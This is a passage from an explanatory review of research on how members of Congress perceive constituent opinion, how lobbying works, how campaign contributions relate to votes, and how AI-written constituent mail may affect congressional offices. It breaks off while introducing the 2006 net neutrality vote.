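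Congressional staff make mistakes similar to those Broockman and Skovron found among state politicians. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that senior staff misjudged opinion in their member's constituency, and that those who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information gave the most skewed estimates. Longer-serving staff were no more accurate.

Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023), in *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, surveyed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland and found that those in all four countries overestimated right-wing opinion on most issues. Broockman and Skovron had suggested that American politicians make the same error because they hear too much from conservatives. They noted that Republicans were 39 per cent more likely than Democrats to have contacted their House member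 in 2008. Pilet and colleagues tested that explanation in their four countries and found no evidence for it.

Research by the political scientist Alexander Furnas raises doubts about the conservative tilt. In an interview with Furnas for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the interviewer said the research confirmed that people's own opinions influence their estimates of public opinion, but gave less support to a general conservative bias. Furnas studied political professionals outside elected office, so his results and the finding of a conservative tilt could both be right about the people they describe.

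The balance of contact has also shifted toward Democrats. In a survey that Neblo (2025) described to a House subcommittee, 25 per cent of Democrats and 19 per cent of Republicans said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. If contact caused the conservative error, the error should have shrunk or reversed by now. Repeating the 2014 survey would be a good way to test this.

### People write to their own side

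Legislators also hear disproportionately from constituents of their own party. In *Preaching to the Choir*, Broockman and Ryan (2016) found that Americans prefer to contact politicians who share their party. A liberal group emailed about 118,000 supporters in states with one senator from each party and randomly chose which senator each person was asked to petition. Signatures were 0.7 percentage points more common when the senator was a Democrat, against a base of 10.9 per cent. The gap was proportionally larger when the group asked for phone calls, and about one in seven of those who sought to call a Democratic senator would not have done so for a Republican.

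Broockman and Ryan compared House districts that a party had narrowly won or lost. People were about 8 percentage points more likely to say they had contacted their representative if their own party had won, against a base of about 31 per cent. The comparison covers only 15 districts, but it suggests that some people stay silent when the other party holds the seat.

The resulting distortion is modest. Of the people who contacted members who had barely won, half belonged to the member's party and 40 per cent to the other party. If 70 per cent of the member's party and 30 per cent of the other party supported a bill in an evenly divided district, true support would be 50 per cent, and about 52 per cent of the mail would support the bill. Even if the parties disagreed completely, that share would be only 56 per cent. Republican members' mail was probably more lopsided than this average in 2008,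 and people who write tend to hold stronger views than others in their party. Still, partisan contact alone could not produce an error of 36 points, so most of that error must have other sources, such as interest groups or politicians' own opinions.

### Would better information help?

The two experiments that gave legislators polling data seem to contradict each other. In the New Mexico experiment described in the previous section, legislators who received Butler and Nickerson's district polling results became much more likely to vote with their constituents. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to view an online dashboard of public opinion in their districts. Despite extensive outreach, only 11 per cent looked at it in the first study and 2.3 per cent in the second, and those who looked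 were no better at estimating what their constituents thought.

The most important difference is probably how legislators got the results. Butler and Nickerson gave them to a randomly chosen half of the legislature, while Kalla and Porter's legislators had to look them up. When so few look, even a large effect on readers barely changes the group average. If the 11 per cent who looked had become 10 points more accurate, the average legislator would have improved by about one point. That does not explain why the readers themselves failed to improve, but there were few of them, particularly in the second study.

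Timing and subject probably mattered too. The New Mexico legislators were about to vote on the proposals in the survey and may have had little idea of local opinion. The dashboard drew on a general national survey from 2016. A legislator who has spent years hearing about guns or abortion may not revise a firm belief because of one website. The experiments also measured different things. A legislator might vote with the district after reading a poll and still estimate percentages badly months later.

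Legislators do respond to some corrections. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (2023) reports a survey experiment with 534 state legislators, who vastly overestimated how hostile the other party's voters were. Giving them accurate information reduced their own support for undemocratic practices. The survey supplied this information, so legislators did not have to seek it out. A group with a good district poll on an AI bill would therefore do better to send the relevant number to the office shortly before the decision than to publish it and hope that staff find it.

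### When software writes the letters

AI-written mail could make it harder for offices to judge how much effort a constituent put into a letter. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent state legislators letters written either by students or by GPT-3, an early language model. Legislators were only slightly less likely to reply to the GPT-3 letters. The experiment measured replies rather than votes, and current models write far better than GPT-3, so it is weak evidence of how persuasive such mail would be today.

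There appears to be no public count of how much AI-written mail Congress receives. Offices were already struggling with volume in 2020, when the average House office received about 65,000 emails. Ohio State University's 2026 summary of Neblo's testimony describes offices flooded with digital messages that rarely feel personal.

AI can word every message in a campaign differently. Software that groups emails by shared text would miss such a campaign, and staff who discount similar letters would have no obvious reason to discount its messages. Checking addresses would not help much either, because real constituents might have used a chatbot to write their messages, and a dishonest campaign could enter local addresses.

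Offices are also using AI themselves, though unevenly. Software vendors have worked on tools to sort incoming mail by issue and eventually draft replies, according to the Congressional Institute. The House produced its first AI guidance after a private 2024 meeting attended by about 150 chiefs of staff, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. One aide told the paper that he used Anthropic's Claude to manage his office's budget for mail and advertisements to constituents. He understood that staff were still not supposed to put constituents' data into AI tools, but admitted that he did not know all the rules. Tews (2026) notes in *Can Congress Use AI?* that staff experience varies and that guidance alone does not always make people confident users.

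If staff stop trusting well-written personal emails, they will probably give more weight to contact that is harder to fake, such as visits, questions at town halls and calls from people they know. That would favour constituents with the time to turn up in person, and established groups such as the local chamber of commerce, which aides can still telephone.

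## What does lobbying achieve?

Lobbying probably changes few legislators' minds, but it can still be a good investment. In a study of federal energy policy, industry lobbying moved the average proposal's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points but brought in more than twice what it cost. Lobbyists seem better at stopping bills than at passing them. Most experiments with lobbyists have found no effect, but they tested a meeting or one or two emails about bills that were already written. Lobbyists may have more influence earlier.

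### Three accounts of how lobbying works

Researchers disagree about what lobbyists do for the groups that pay them. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, compared two established accounts with a new one of their own.

The exchange account treats lobbying as a trade, usually of campaign money for votes. The parties can't write the deal down or enforce it, so it depends on trust or repeated dealings. If this account is right, groups should concentrate on legislators whose votes they might win, and groups with nothing to trade should struggle to get a meeting. But few think tanks and public interest groups have a PAC, and congressional offices still invite them to testify.

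In the persuasion account, lobbyists know things that legislators don't, such as how a policy would work or how the district would react, and they pass on whatever helps their case. Legislators have to allow for the chance that a lobbyist is misleading them. If lobbying works this way, lobbyists should spend most of their time on undecided legislators and visit allies mainly when opponents are trying to win them over. In practice, they spend most of their time on allies and rarely approach undecided legislators.

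Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists help legislators who already agree with them. A legislator cares about many issues and has too little staff time for all of them, while a lobbyist specialises in a few. The lobbyist can supply research, vote counts, draft amendments and speeches, so the legislator gets more done on a goal they share. They call this help a legislative subsidy.

| Account | Who gets the lobbyist's time | What changes if lobbying works |
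|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Legislators whose votes a group might win | Votes |
| Persuasion | Undecided legislators, and allies whom opponents are courting | Beliefs, and then votes |
| Subsidy | Committed allies, especially those with power over the bill | The amount of work allies do on the issue |

An example with invented numbers shows why a subsidy should go to the strongest allies. Suppose a senator's staff work 40 hours a week, 10 of them on the imagined AI bill, and a lobbyist does those 10 hours of work for them. If the senator's priorities stay the same, staff will put a quarter of the freed time back into the bill and the rest into other issues, so the bill gains only 2.5 hours. An office that already spends three-quarters of its time on the bill would put 7.5 of the 10 freed hours back into it.

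Lobbyists can get more for their effort by offering help that a legislator's office has to match. For example, a lobbyist might suggest an amendment and develop it with an aide. If the lobbyist puts in an hour for every hour the aide spends, and the aide still spends 10, the bill gets 20 hours of work instead of 10.

Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, but think the conditions for it are relatively uncommon. If they are right, roll-call studies will miss most of what lobbyists do, because an allied legislator would have voted yes anyway and the lobbyist contributed the amendment or the deal that got the bill to a vote.

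### Do the groups with the most money win?

Journalists and researchers tend to pick dramatic cases of lobbying, which are a poor guide to how often it works. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, drew a random sample instead. They chose organisations from federal lobbying reports, with the most active ones most likely to be selected, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, including trade with China and how Medicaid pays social workers. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for four years.

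Policy changed on 41 per cent of the issues. Defending the existing policy was one of the best predictors of success. Money predicted much less. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

Five per cent could still matter to the side with less money. If half of all sides were richer and half of all sides won, a link of that strength would mean that richer sides won about 61 per cent of the time and poorer sides about 39 per cent. The true link is weaker, and the University of North Carolina's magazine Endeavors reported that the team found no correlation between money spent and which side won.

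A large part of the explanation, according to Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, is that rich and poor groups often work on the same side. A citizens' group with a small budget may work with a large company on one bill and against it on the next.

Even a rich coalition without opponents can fail. In 1999 a telecommunications company and two trade associations tried to abolish a 3 per cent federal tax on phone services. Nearly 100 groups, including consumer groups, backed them, and nobody organised against them. They found a junior House member to lead the effort. Then the economy weakened, and Congress lost interest in tax cuts outside the President's plan.

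The study also gives some support to the subsidy account. About 40 per cent of the 2,221 people and organisations that played a major part in these issues were government officials, and the researchers met very few neutral decision-makers. Lobbyists mostly worked alongside officials who had already taken a side.

None of this shows that money has little influence on policy overall. Existing law may already reflect what richer groups won decades ago. A company content with the law has no reason to ask for a change, so a study of attempts to change policy will not count that law as a success for the company.

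### How a tiny effect can pay

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, tried to measure the effect of lobbying. She tracked 538 energy policies from bill to bill through the 110th Congress (2007–2008). A solar energy tax credit, for instance, failed as part of an energy bill and then became law as part of the bank bailout. Only 5 of the 445 bills in her data passed, but 45 of the 538 policies (8.4 per cent) became law.

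Kang grouped the biggest energy lobbies into four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables. A policy became law 23 per cent of the time when all four lobbied on it, and under 1 per cent of the time when fewer than four did. The gap does not measure the effect of lobbying, because companies have more reason to lobby on proposals that might pass.

To separate the two, Kang built a model in which each coalition spends on a policy until another dollar would bring only a dollar of expected benefit. She fitted it to data on which policies the coalitions lobbied on, how much they spent in total and which policies passed. Lobbying shifted a policy's chance of becoming law by 0.054 percentage points on average, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.021 to 0.415. When both sides lobbied, about a fifth of their combined effect cancelled out.

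In the model, if a policy starts with probability π and one supporter spends s dollars, its new probability is (π + b × s^0.2885) ÷ (1 + b × s^0.2885), where Kang estimates b at 0.00000673. For $3 million, s^0.2885 is about 74, and multiplying by b gives about 0.0005. A policy that starts with no chance would end with a chance of about 0.05 per cent. Because the exponent is small, doubling the money increases the effect by only about 22 per cent.

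If the money comes from an opponent, the new probability is π ÷ (1 + b × s^0.2885), and b is about 24 times as large. The table applies both formulas to a policy worth $1 billion to the lobbying coalition, in the best case for each side. Nobody else lobbies, and the policy's starting probability is zero when a supporter lobbies and one when an opponent does.

| Amount spent | Gain for a supporter (points) | Value of that gain | Cut for an opponent (points) | Value of that cut |
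|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 | $50,000 | 0.120 | $1.2 million |
| $66,000 | 0.017 | $170,000 | 0.399 | $4.0 million |
| $3 million | 0.050 | $500,000 | 1.191 | $11.9 million |

A supporter who spends $66,000 makes a profit of $104,000 from a change too small for anyone in Washington to notice. A supporter who spends $3 million loses $2.5 million, while an opponent who spends the same amount gains about $9 million. The average effect across all policies, 0.054 percentage points, would be worth $540,000 on a $1 billion policy. The coal coalition spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied, which would leave a profit of $248,000, or 85 per cent. Kang estimates higher returns, of 137 to 152 per cent, by comparing each coalition's result with what would have happened if it had stayed out and its rivals had adjusted.

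In *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, a summary for general readers, Kang (2015) says that one group would have to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chances of enactment by 1.2 percentage points. In the full paper, the 1.2-point change applies only to a group opposing the policy. A group supporting it would raise the policy's chances by 0.05 points for the same money.

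The top row of the table shows why the model should not be taken too literally, since no company can count on buying a $1.2 million benefit for $1,000. The result comes from the shape of the curve, which Kang had to assume because lobbying reports do not show how much a group spent on each policy. The estimate for an opponent spending $3 million is also very uncertain, with an interval from a cut of 2.5 points to no effect. When Kang tried a different formula, the gap between supporters and opponents disappeared.

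### The Waxman-Markey climate bill

Lobbying may matter far more on a prominent bill. The Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits, passed the House in 2009 but died in the Senate. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode calculated that lobbying cut its chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 per cent, according to Fernandez (2019), in *Climate Undermined by Lobbying*. They put the expected climate damage from that drop at $60 billion.

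Meng and Rode used a prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would become law, to find out which companies stood to gain or lose. If a company's share price tended to fall when the odds of passage rose, investors must have expected the bill to hurt it. They then compared these expected gains and losses with what each company spent on lobbying.

Companies that expected to lose from the Waxman–Markey climate bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain, according to *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy*, a summary from Meng's research centre, emLab. Extra spending brought diminishing returns on both sides. The expected winners spent more in total, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, but the bill's chances still fell.

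The 13-point estimate is about 240 times Kang's average. Much of the difference comes from the policies studied. Most of Kang's were obscure and unlikely to pass, while Waxman-Markey had a real chance of passing. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on it, more than the whole energy sector spent on all its lobbying in the two years Kang studied.

Kang's formula can produce a similar number. If a single opponent spent $350 million against a bill with a 55 per cent chance of passing, the formula predicts that the chance would fall by only 2.5 points. If ten opponents split the same spending equally, the predicted fall is 11 points, because each opponent's first dollars have the most effect. This calculation uses sums much larger than those Kang applied the formula to, and it ignores spending by supporters, but it suggests that the two studies conflict less than they appear to.

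Both estimates depend on a model of how companies decide how much to spend on lobbying, and Meng and Rode's estimate covers one bill. Their finding that opponents had the advantage is more credible because Baumgartner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from interviews.

### Why blocking a bill is easier than passing one

A bill has to pass every stage to become law, so its opponents need to win only once. Suppose the imagined AI bill has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of five stages: a House committee, the House floor, a Senate committee, the Senate floor and the President. Its overall chance is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. If supporters make success certain at one stage, the overall chance rises by 8 points to 41 per cent, but if opponents make it impossible at one stage, the chance falls by 33 points to zero.

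Supporters also have to get Congress to pay attention. When the American Optometric Association wanted federal money for residency training, its lobbyist did not plan to approach the press. Opponents of an obscure bill can wait, and Baumgartner and colleagues found that opponents often saw no need to speak up against a proposal that was unlikely to pass.

Opponents usually have the simpler argument as well, because they can point to the unknown consequences of a new law, while supporters must show that it will work. For example, a company can argue that an untested safety rule might damage a growing industry without having to prove that it would.

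The same advantages would help a safety group that wanted to stop a federal preemption bill. They favor whichever side prefers existing law, and in AI policy that is not always the industry.

### What happens when chance decides who gets lobbied?

Experiments test persuasion more directly. Camp and colleagues ran four between 2016 and 2018 with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. In each, a lobbyist sent or presented policy information to randomly chosen legislators.

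The first study involved 81 members of the lower house in a southern state. The lobbyist was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who campaigned on veterans' issues. He briefed legislators in person on some of 16 veterans' bills, and met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. A staff member of the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave the same information to other legislators. The researchers then recorded which legislators cosponsored the bills.

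Legislators cosponsored 16.3 per cent of the bills on which they got no briefing, 13.5 per cent of those the advocate briefed them on and 26.7 per cent of those the staffer briefed them on. But by chance, more of the staffer's briefings were on the two most popular bills. Adjusting for that cut his estimated effect from 10 percentage points to 4, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could easily be zero. A trial from the year before provides better evidence of his influence. In that trial, he raised cosponsorship in the same legislature by about 5 points.

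The advocate's adjusted effect was −1.2 points, with an interval of roughly −5 to +3, which rules out a large gain from his briefings. The gap between the adjusted effects for staff and the advocate is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it does not establish Camp and colleagues' suggestion that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists.

The other three trials took place in a northern state with a full-time legislature. In the first, a private college's lobbyist emailed legislators a one-page report on two budget items, student aid and building grants. The lobbyist repeated the trial a year later, adding paper copies. The president of a college trade association ran the third. The trials measured whether legislators tweeted their support. Very few did in any group, and none did in the final trial. Legislators who received the college's report were 1 to 1.5 percentage points less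 likely to tweet than those who did not, a difference well within the range of chance.

Tweets are a weak measure of support, and some legislators probably never saw the emails. The in-person briefings avoided both problems and still had no detectable effect. Yan's trial of phone calls from an interest group's staff, described earlier, also detected no effect.

One experiment did find a large effect, and suggests that the setting matters. For *Social Lobbying* (2022), Christian Grose and colleagues worked with a lobbying firm in California and randomly divided the legislature into three groups. The firm asked one group for a meeting in their Capitol offices, invited another to a local restaurant and left the third alone. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a state policy and post about it on social media.

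In one experiment, legislators whom a lobbying firm met at a restaurant were more than 25 points more likely to support the policy than those it met in an office or did not contact, according to *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the researchers' own article in Good Authority. Office meetings did no better than no contact. Camp and colleagues put the effect in the same experiment at 12 points. The larger figure may cover only legislators who actually had the meeting, and the smaller one everyone the firm invited.

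California has 120 legislators, so each group had about 40, and 12 points is roughly five people. The outcome was a social media post, which is a much smaller commitment than a vote. One of the researchers is also a partner in a lobbying firm. Still, the dinner had the most effect on legislators who were already close to the group's position, as the subsidy account predicts. It seems to have prompted allies to act, and there is less sign that it changed anyone's mind.

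### Long relationships and the drafting of bills

A lobbyist could object that these experiments did not test most of the job. Good lobbyists spend years getting to know legislators and their staff, and they try to shape a bill before anyone introduces it. One more briefing on a finished bill may add very little to that.

Camp and colleagues' trials measured what one extra contact added, not the effect of lobbying as a whole. All three lobbyists already had good relationships in the legislature, including with legislators who got no briefing, so any benefit of those relationships would be present in both groups. The trials also left out some of the legislators with the most control over the agenda. The college's lobbyist had to contact party leaders whatever the lottery decided, so the researchers excluded them, and the trade association's trial excluded holders of key committee posts as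 well.

There is some evidence that clients pay lobbyists for their relationships with legislators. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. Kang reports that these lobbyists' revenue fell by 24 per cent when the senator left office. The departure did not change what the lobbyists knew about policy and procedure, so clients must have been paying for the connection. The lobbyists kept most of their revenue, which suggests that clients also valued their expertise or other contacts.

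The fall in revenue does not show that the connection changed any laws. Clients might overrate a familiar name, or pay for early news about a bill without influencing it. Kang suspects that much of the benefit goes to the lobbyists. Access is easier to demonstrate than influence. Kalla and Broockman found that congressional offices were more willing to meet with people who identified themselves as donors than with ordinary constituents.

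It is also unclear whether lobbying for longer makes a proposal more likely to pass. Baumgartner and colleagues describe a plan to fund hearing tests for newborns that circulated in Congress for a decade before members put it into a larger package. But Kang found that only two of the 493 energy policies that failed in 2007 and 2008 became law in the following four years. Both dealt with oil spills, and Congress passed them after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Kang matched the wording of provisions, so she could have missed an idea that came back in a different form.

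There is even less evidence on how lobbying affects drafting. Kang began with policies that members had already introduced, so her estimates leave out any proposal that lobbying kept from being introduced, and she warns that they do not show what would happen if Congress banned lobbying. A company that gets an exemption into the first draft of a bill will not appear to have changed the bill's chance of passing, even if the exemption was all the company wanted.

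Researchers could test whether lobbyists' help leads allied legislators to do more work, as Hall and Deardorff expect. A lobbying group would offer drafting help to a random half of the legislators who already support its cause, and the researchers would compare how many amendments each half introduced and which provisions survived markup. None of the experiments with lobbyists has measured this extra work.

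## Do campaign contributions change votes?

Campaign contributions probably change some votes, mainly on narrow bills where one industry has a lot at stake and few voters are watching. On broad questions that divide the parties, ideology and party explain most votes. The best evidence comes from following the same legislators or districts through repeated votes on one issue, though even then it is hard to rule out that donors simply give to legislators who already agree with them. In the 2006 House vote on network neutrality, members' votes correlated with contributions from telecom and internet companies, but the money probably did not decide the result.

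### A quarter of tests or a third of votes

Two reviews of much the same research seem to disagree. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) surveyed nearly 40 articles on PAC contributions and votes in Congress. In three out of four tests, contributions either had no statistically significant effect or were associated with votes against the donor's interests. *A Meta‐Analysis of Campaign Contributions' Impact on Roll Call Voting* (Roscoe and Jenkins, 2005) pooled more than 350 tests from over 30 studies and concluded that contributions affect about a third of roll-call votes.

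The two estimates, a quarter and a third, are close. If money never mattered and the tests were unbiased, only about 2.5 per cent of them would show a significant effect in the donor's favour, so even a quarter is far more than chance would produce. But many of these results could come from donors giving to legislators who already agree with them. Roscoe and Jenkins found that studies were less likely to report an effect if they took legislators' ideology into account, and their estimate of a third allows for that. Small samples, on the other hand, lower the count because they miss real effects. Neither count measures how large the effects are, and Ansolabehere and colleagues note that few of the articles reported enough to calculate that.

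Jenkins, one of the two researchers behind the pooled estimate, found a similar pattern in three state legislatures. Contributions affected a significant minority of votes there, more often when the money came from business or labour.

Ansolabehere and colleagues also ran their own test, using the US Chamber of Commerce's ratings of House members from 1978 to 1994. The Chamber, a business lobby, picks 12 to 20 bills in each Congress and scores members from 0 to 100 by how often they vote for its position. In a conventional comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points in a member's score, compared with more than 30 points for a change in the party holding the seat. When the researchers compared each legislator only with their own record in other years, the effect of money disappeared.

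That result is good evidence that business money in general does not make members more pro-business overall. It is weaker evidence about whether one industry's money changes votes on one bill. A member who changed one vote for one donor would move by 5 to 8 points on a scale built from 12 to 20 bills, and that change could easily go undetected among members who changed for other reasons. Total corporate giving also mixes money from firms that care about the bill with money from firms that don't.

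Ansolabehere and colleagues take up a question the economist Gordon Tullock raised in 1972: if money buys policy, why do donors spend so little? Defence contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million in the 2000 election cycle, a year in which the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. PACs could give a candidate $10,000 over two years, but their average contribution was $1,700, and 40 per cent of the Fortune 500 had no PAC. Companies that believed contributions brought huge returns would surely give more. Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that most people give to campaigns much as they give to charity, because they care about the cause and can afford it.

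This explains small individual donors better than industry PACs, as the researchers partly concede, since economic groups do seem to give strategically. Another possible answer to Tullock's puzzle is that legislators with power over an industry may demand money by threatening regulation or hostile oversight. Companies would then pay to be left alone and receive no new benefit.

Another objection is that researchers have measured the money badly. *Fifty Shades of Green* (Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen, 2017) counted contributions from executives, trade associations and outside groups as well as PACs. It found over $90 million from finance and real estate for House races in 2007 and 2008, while an earlier dataset had slightly more than $50 million. Random errors in measuring money make its effect look smaller than it is, so some of the null results may come from poor data.

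### The same issue, voted on twice

When legislators vote on the same question more than once, researchers can test whether changes in the contributions each member receives are correlated with changes in that member's vote.

*Can Special Interests Buy Congressional Votes?* (Stratmann, 2002) compared House votes in 1991 and 1998 on repealing the Glass-Steagall Act, a Depression-era law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Banks, insurers and securities firms wanted different outcomes, so money came from several sides. Changes in contributions predicted changes in votes, contributions from rival groups partly offset each other, and junior members responded more than senior ones. But a representative who came to support deregulation for other reasons would also have attracted more money from banks.

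A second pair of votes concerned the federal sugar programme, which keeps American sugar prices high. In 2013 the House voted 221 to 206 against an amendment to cut the programme back. The sugar industry then raised its contributions to House incumbents by more than half after inflation, and in 2018 the House rejected a similar amendment by 278 to 137. Among the 93 districts that changed sides, the estimated chance of a vote for reform was about 75 per cent if the member received no sugar money and about 20 per cent if the member received $15,500.

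A drop of 55 points for $15,500 is hard to believe. Sugar money rose and support for reform fell across the whole House, so anything else that turned members against the amendment could look like an effect of money. Forty-seven members who had backed reform in 2013 voted against it in 2018. Their sugar contributions rose by about two-thirds, only a little faster than those of incumbents in general. In another 32 districts, a newcomer who voted against the amendment replaced a supporter of reform, and sugar money there rose by about 300 per cent. Comparing each district with itself over time does not control for a new member's views, and the industry may have given to newcomers who already agreed with it.

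Sugar may also be an unusual case. Contributions should be most likely to change votes on an issue like this one, where the benefits are concentrated and there is almost no organised opposition. In 2018 the sugar industry gave House incumbents $5.2 million, while the three largest candy companies, which would benefit from cheaper sugar, gave about $153,000 between them. Consumers lose roughly $10 each a year, too little for most to notice.

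Ferguson and colleagues followed about 120 House Democrats who had voted for the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial regulation in 2010, through five later votes to weaken it between 2013 and 2015. On some of these votes 3 per cent of the Democrats sided with the banks, and on one 30 per cent did. For every $100,000 a member had received from finance, the odds of siding with the banks were 13.9 per cent higher. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a member had a 25.8 per cent chance of siding with the banks, the average in December 2014, another $100,000 would raise it to 28.4 per cent.

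Ferguson and colleagues' model relies partly on comparing different members, although they describe each member as his or her own control. It estimates the effect of traits that never changed during the period, such as sitting on the Financial Services Committee, and it can do that only by comparing members who had the trait with members who didn't. Those comparisons could mislead, because banks may have given most to the Democrats they knew to be sympathetic. Some votes also involved issues other than banking. In December 2014, for example, lobbyists had got the provision into a bill funding the government, so a Democrat might have voted yes to keep the government open.

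Members who are about to leave Congress offer another test, since they have no more campaigns to pay for. If contributions had been buying their votes, those votes should change in their last term. Bronars and Lott (1997) found little change and concluded that donors choose legislators who already agree with them. Among the Democrats in the Dodd-Frank votes, however, the odds of siding with the banks were nearly three times as high for those who left the House after 2014. Ferguson and colleagues suspect that some were trying to impress future employers, which would make the last term a less reliable test.

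### Bills that barely pass

A donor who wants a bill to pass gains nothing from buying votes that don't change the outcome. In *Vote Buying in the US Congress*, Matter, Roberti and Slotwinski (2019) reasoned that interest groups would therefore pay for just enough votes to pass a close bill. If so, unusually few bills should narrowly fail and unusually many should narrowly pass.

The researchers examined 12,404 House roll calls between 1990 and 2014 and found more that narrowly passed than narrowly failed. At the rates they estimated, a band one percentage point wide would contain about 285 roll calls just above the passing threshold and about 154 just below it. They also added up all contributions to House members in the four weeks before and after each vote. Members received more around bills that narrowly passed than around bills that narrowly failed, and the difference was already present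 in the days before the vote, so donors were not merely rewarding a result.

Several further checks fit the theory. The jump in donations came mainly from money to members who voted yes, and the excess of narrow passages came mainly from bills that interest groups were likely to care about. Small individual donations, which probably express support rather than buy anything, showed no jump. In election years, narrow passages were about three times as common as narrow defeats, while in other years the difference was small enough to be due to chance. ZEW Mannheim's *Interest Groups in the US Influence Voting Behaviour on Contested Bills*, a summary from a German research institute that took part in the study, adds that donations around contested votes rise in election years.

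The pile-up alone proves little. Leaders control the agenda, so a Speaker can delay a bill that is two votes short until it has enough support, and members also trade votes with each other. Matter and colleagues accept that these practices could produce the pile-up but argue that they would not produce a matching jump in donations.

Party leaders could be behind both the donations and the votes, though. Before a close vote that matters to the party, leaders press wavering members and may also encourage allied donors to give to them. The donations would then arrive around the time of the vote without having changed it. The data do not show which bill each gift was meant for, so this explanation remains possible. Even so, the study makes it harder to argue that contributions are only a form of participation, because people who give for the pleasure of it have little reason to time their gifts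 around close votes.

### Money that works through parties

Selling (2023), in *Either with Us or Against Us*, argues that most studies miss much of the effect of contributions because they look for influence on the members who receive the money, while members now raise money largely to help their party win a majority. He compared 5,578 company positions on 745 bills with votes in the House and Senate. Members were more likely to vote a company's way if it gave disproportionately to their party, even if it had given them nothing. Members of the other party were less likely to do so, by almost as much. Receiving money directly had a smaller effect.

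Suppose a company gives mostly to Republicans in a House of 220 Republicans and 215 Democrats. If the contributions make each Republican 2 percentage points more likely to vote the company's way and each Democrat 2 points less likely, the company gains an average of 4.4 Republican votes and loses 4.3 Democratic ones. Its net gain would be only 0.1 votes, even though the contributions affected every member.

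Companies giving to members who already agree with them could produce a similar pattern, including the penalty from the other party. Selling's result is still useful for interpreting older studies, because if a company's money influences members who never received any, comparing recipients with non-recipients will understate its effect.

### Why donors may not profit

If contributions buy useful votes, donors should benefit from them. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch tested this in *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020) by comparing companies whose favoured candidate narrowly won with companies whose candidate narrowly lost. Luck partly decides close races, so the two groups should be alike in other ways. The companies that had backed winners did no better than those that had backed losers.

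Fouirnaies and Fowler studied a similar question in the insurance industry, which the states regulate. Because rules on corporate contributions differ between states and have changed over time, the researchers could check whether insurers got better treatment where they could legally contribute. Insurers did contribute when allowed, but the researchers found no sign that they got better treatment.

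These results do not contradict the evidence on votes, partly because a vote can be valuable to a company but worth too little to show up in its accounts or share price. Suppose the imagined AI bill would cost a company $1 billion, and one more friendly House member cuts the bill's chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point. That member is worth $1 million to the company, a hundred times the $10,000 its PAC may give a candidate over a primary and a general election. But $1 million is only 0.002 per cent of the value of a $50 billion company, whose shares may move by 1 per cent on an ordinary day.

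Contributions that change a few votes may still not change the law. Rivals' contributions can offset a company's own, as Stratmann found for banks and insurers, and so can opposition from the party the company neglected.

Comparing companies that backed winners with companies that backed losers can also miss benefits from contributions. A company whose candidate loses can give to the winner soon afterwards, and companies already give mainly to incumbents, members of powerful committees and the majority party. If both groups end up with a friendly legislator in the seat, the comparison will show no difference even if having one is valuable. Benefits to an entire industry, such as the sugar programme, also reach companies that backed the loser or gave nothing, so the comparison misses those too.

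Still, the null results limit how large the typical return on a contribution can be. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Stratmann which implies that $192,000 of sugar contributions in 1985 protected benefits worth more than $5 billion over five years. If returns on that scale were common, researchers should see some trace of them, and far more companies would give the maximum.

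### Contributions and meetings

Contributions have a clearer effect on who gets a meeting. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, discussed earlier, a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All the members who would attend had donated to campaigns, but a lottery decided whether each office was told this or only that they were constituents.

When offices believed the visitors were ordinary constituents, 2.4 per cent offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 12.5 per cent when they knew the visitors were donors. When other senior staff are included, donors got a senior person three to four times as often.

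Because the experiment randomly assigned what each office heard, donors giving to legislators who were already friendly to them cannot explain the gap. Only a dozen or so offices offered a meeting at the highest level, however, so the true ratio could be much lower or higher. Seven out of eight offices did not offer donors a meeting at that level. The offices were responding to news that these people had given money, which may have suggested future gifts. The experiment did not measure how anyone voted.

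The experiments with lobbyists mostly found that one more meeting had no effect. Access could still matter if it lets lobbyists help allies with drafting and committee work.

### Telecom money and network neutrality in 2006

Network neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all online content equally. Without it, a cable company could charge a video site for faster delivery and deliver competing sites' videos more slowly. In June 2006 Edward Markey, then a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, proposed adding neutrality rules to a telecommunications bill. His amendment lost by 152 votes to 269 in the full House's first vote on the question.

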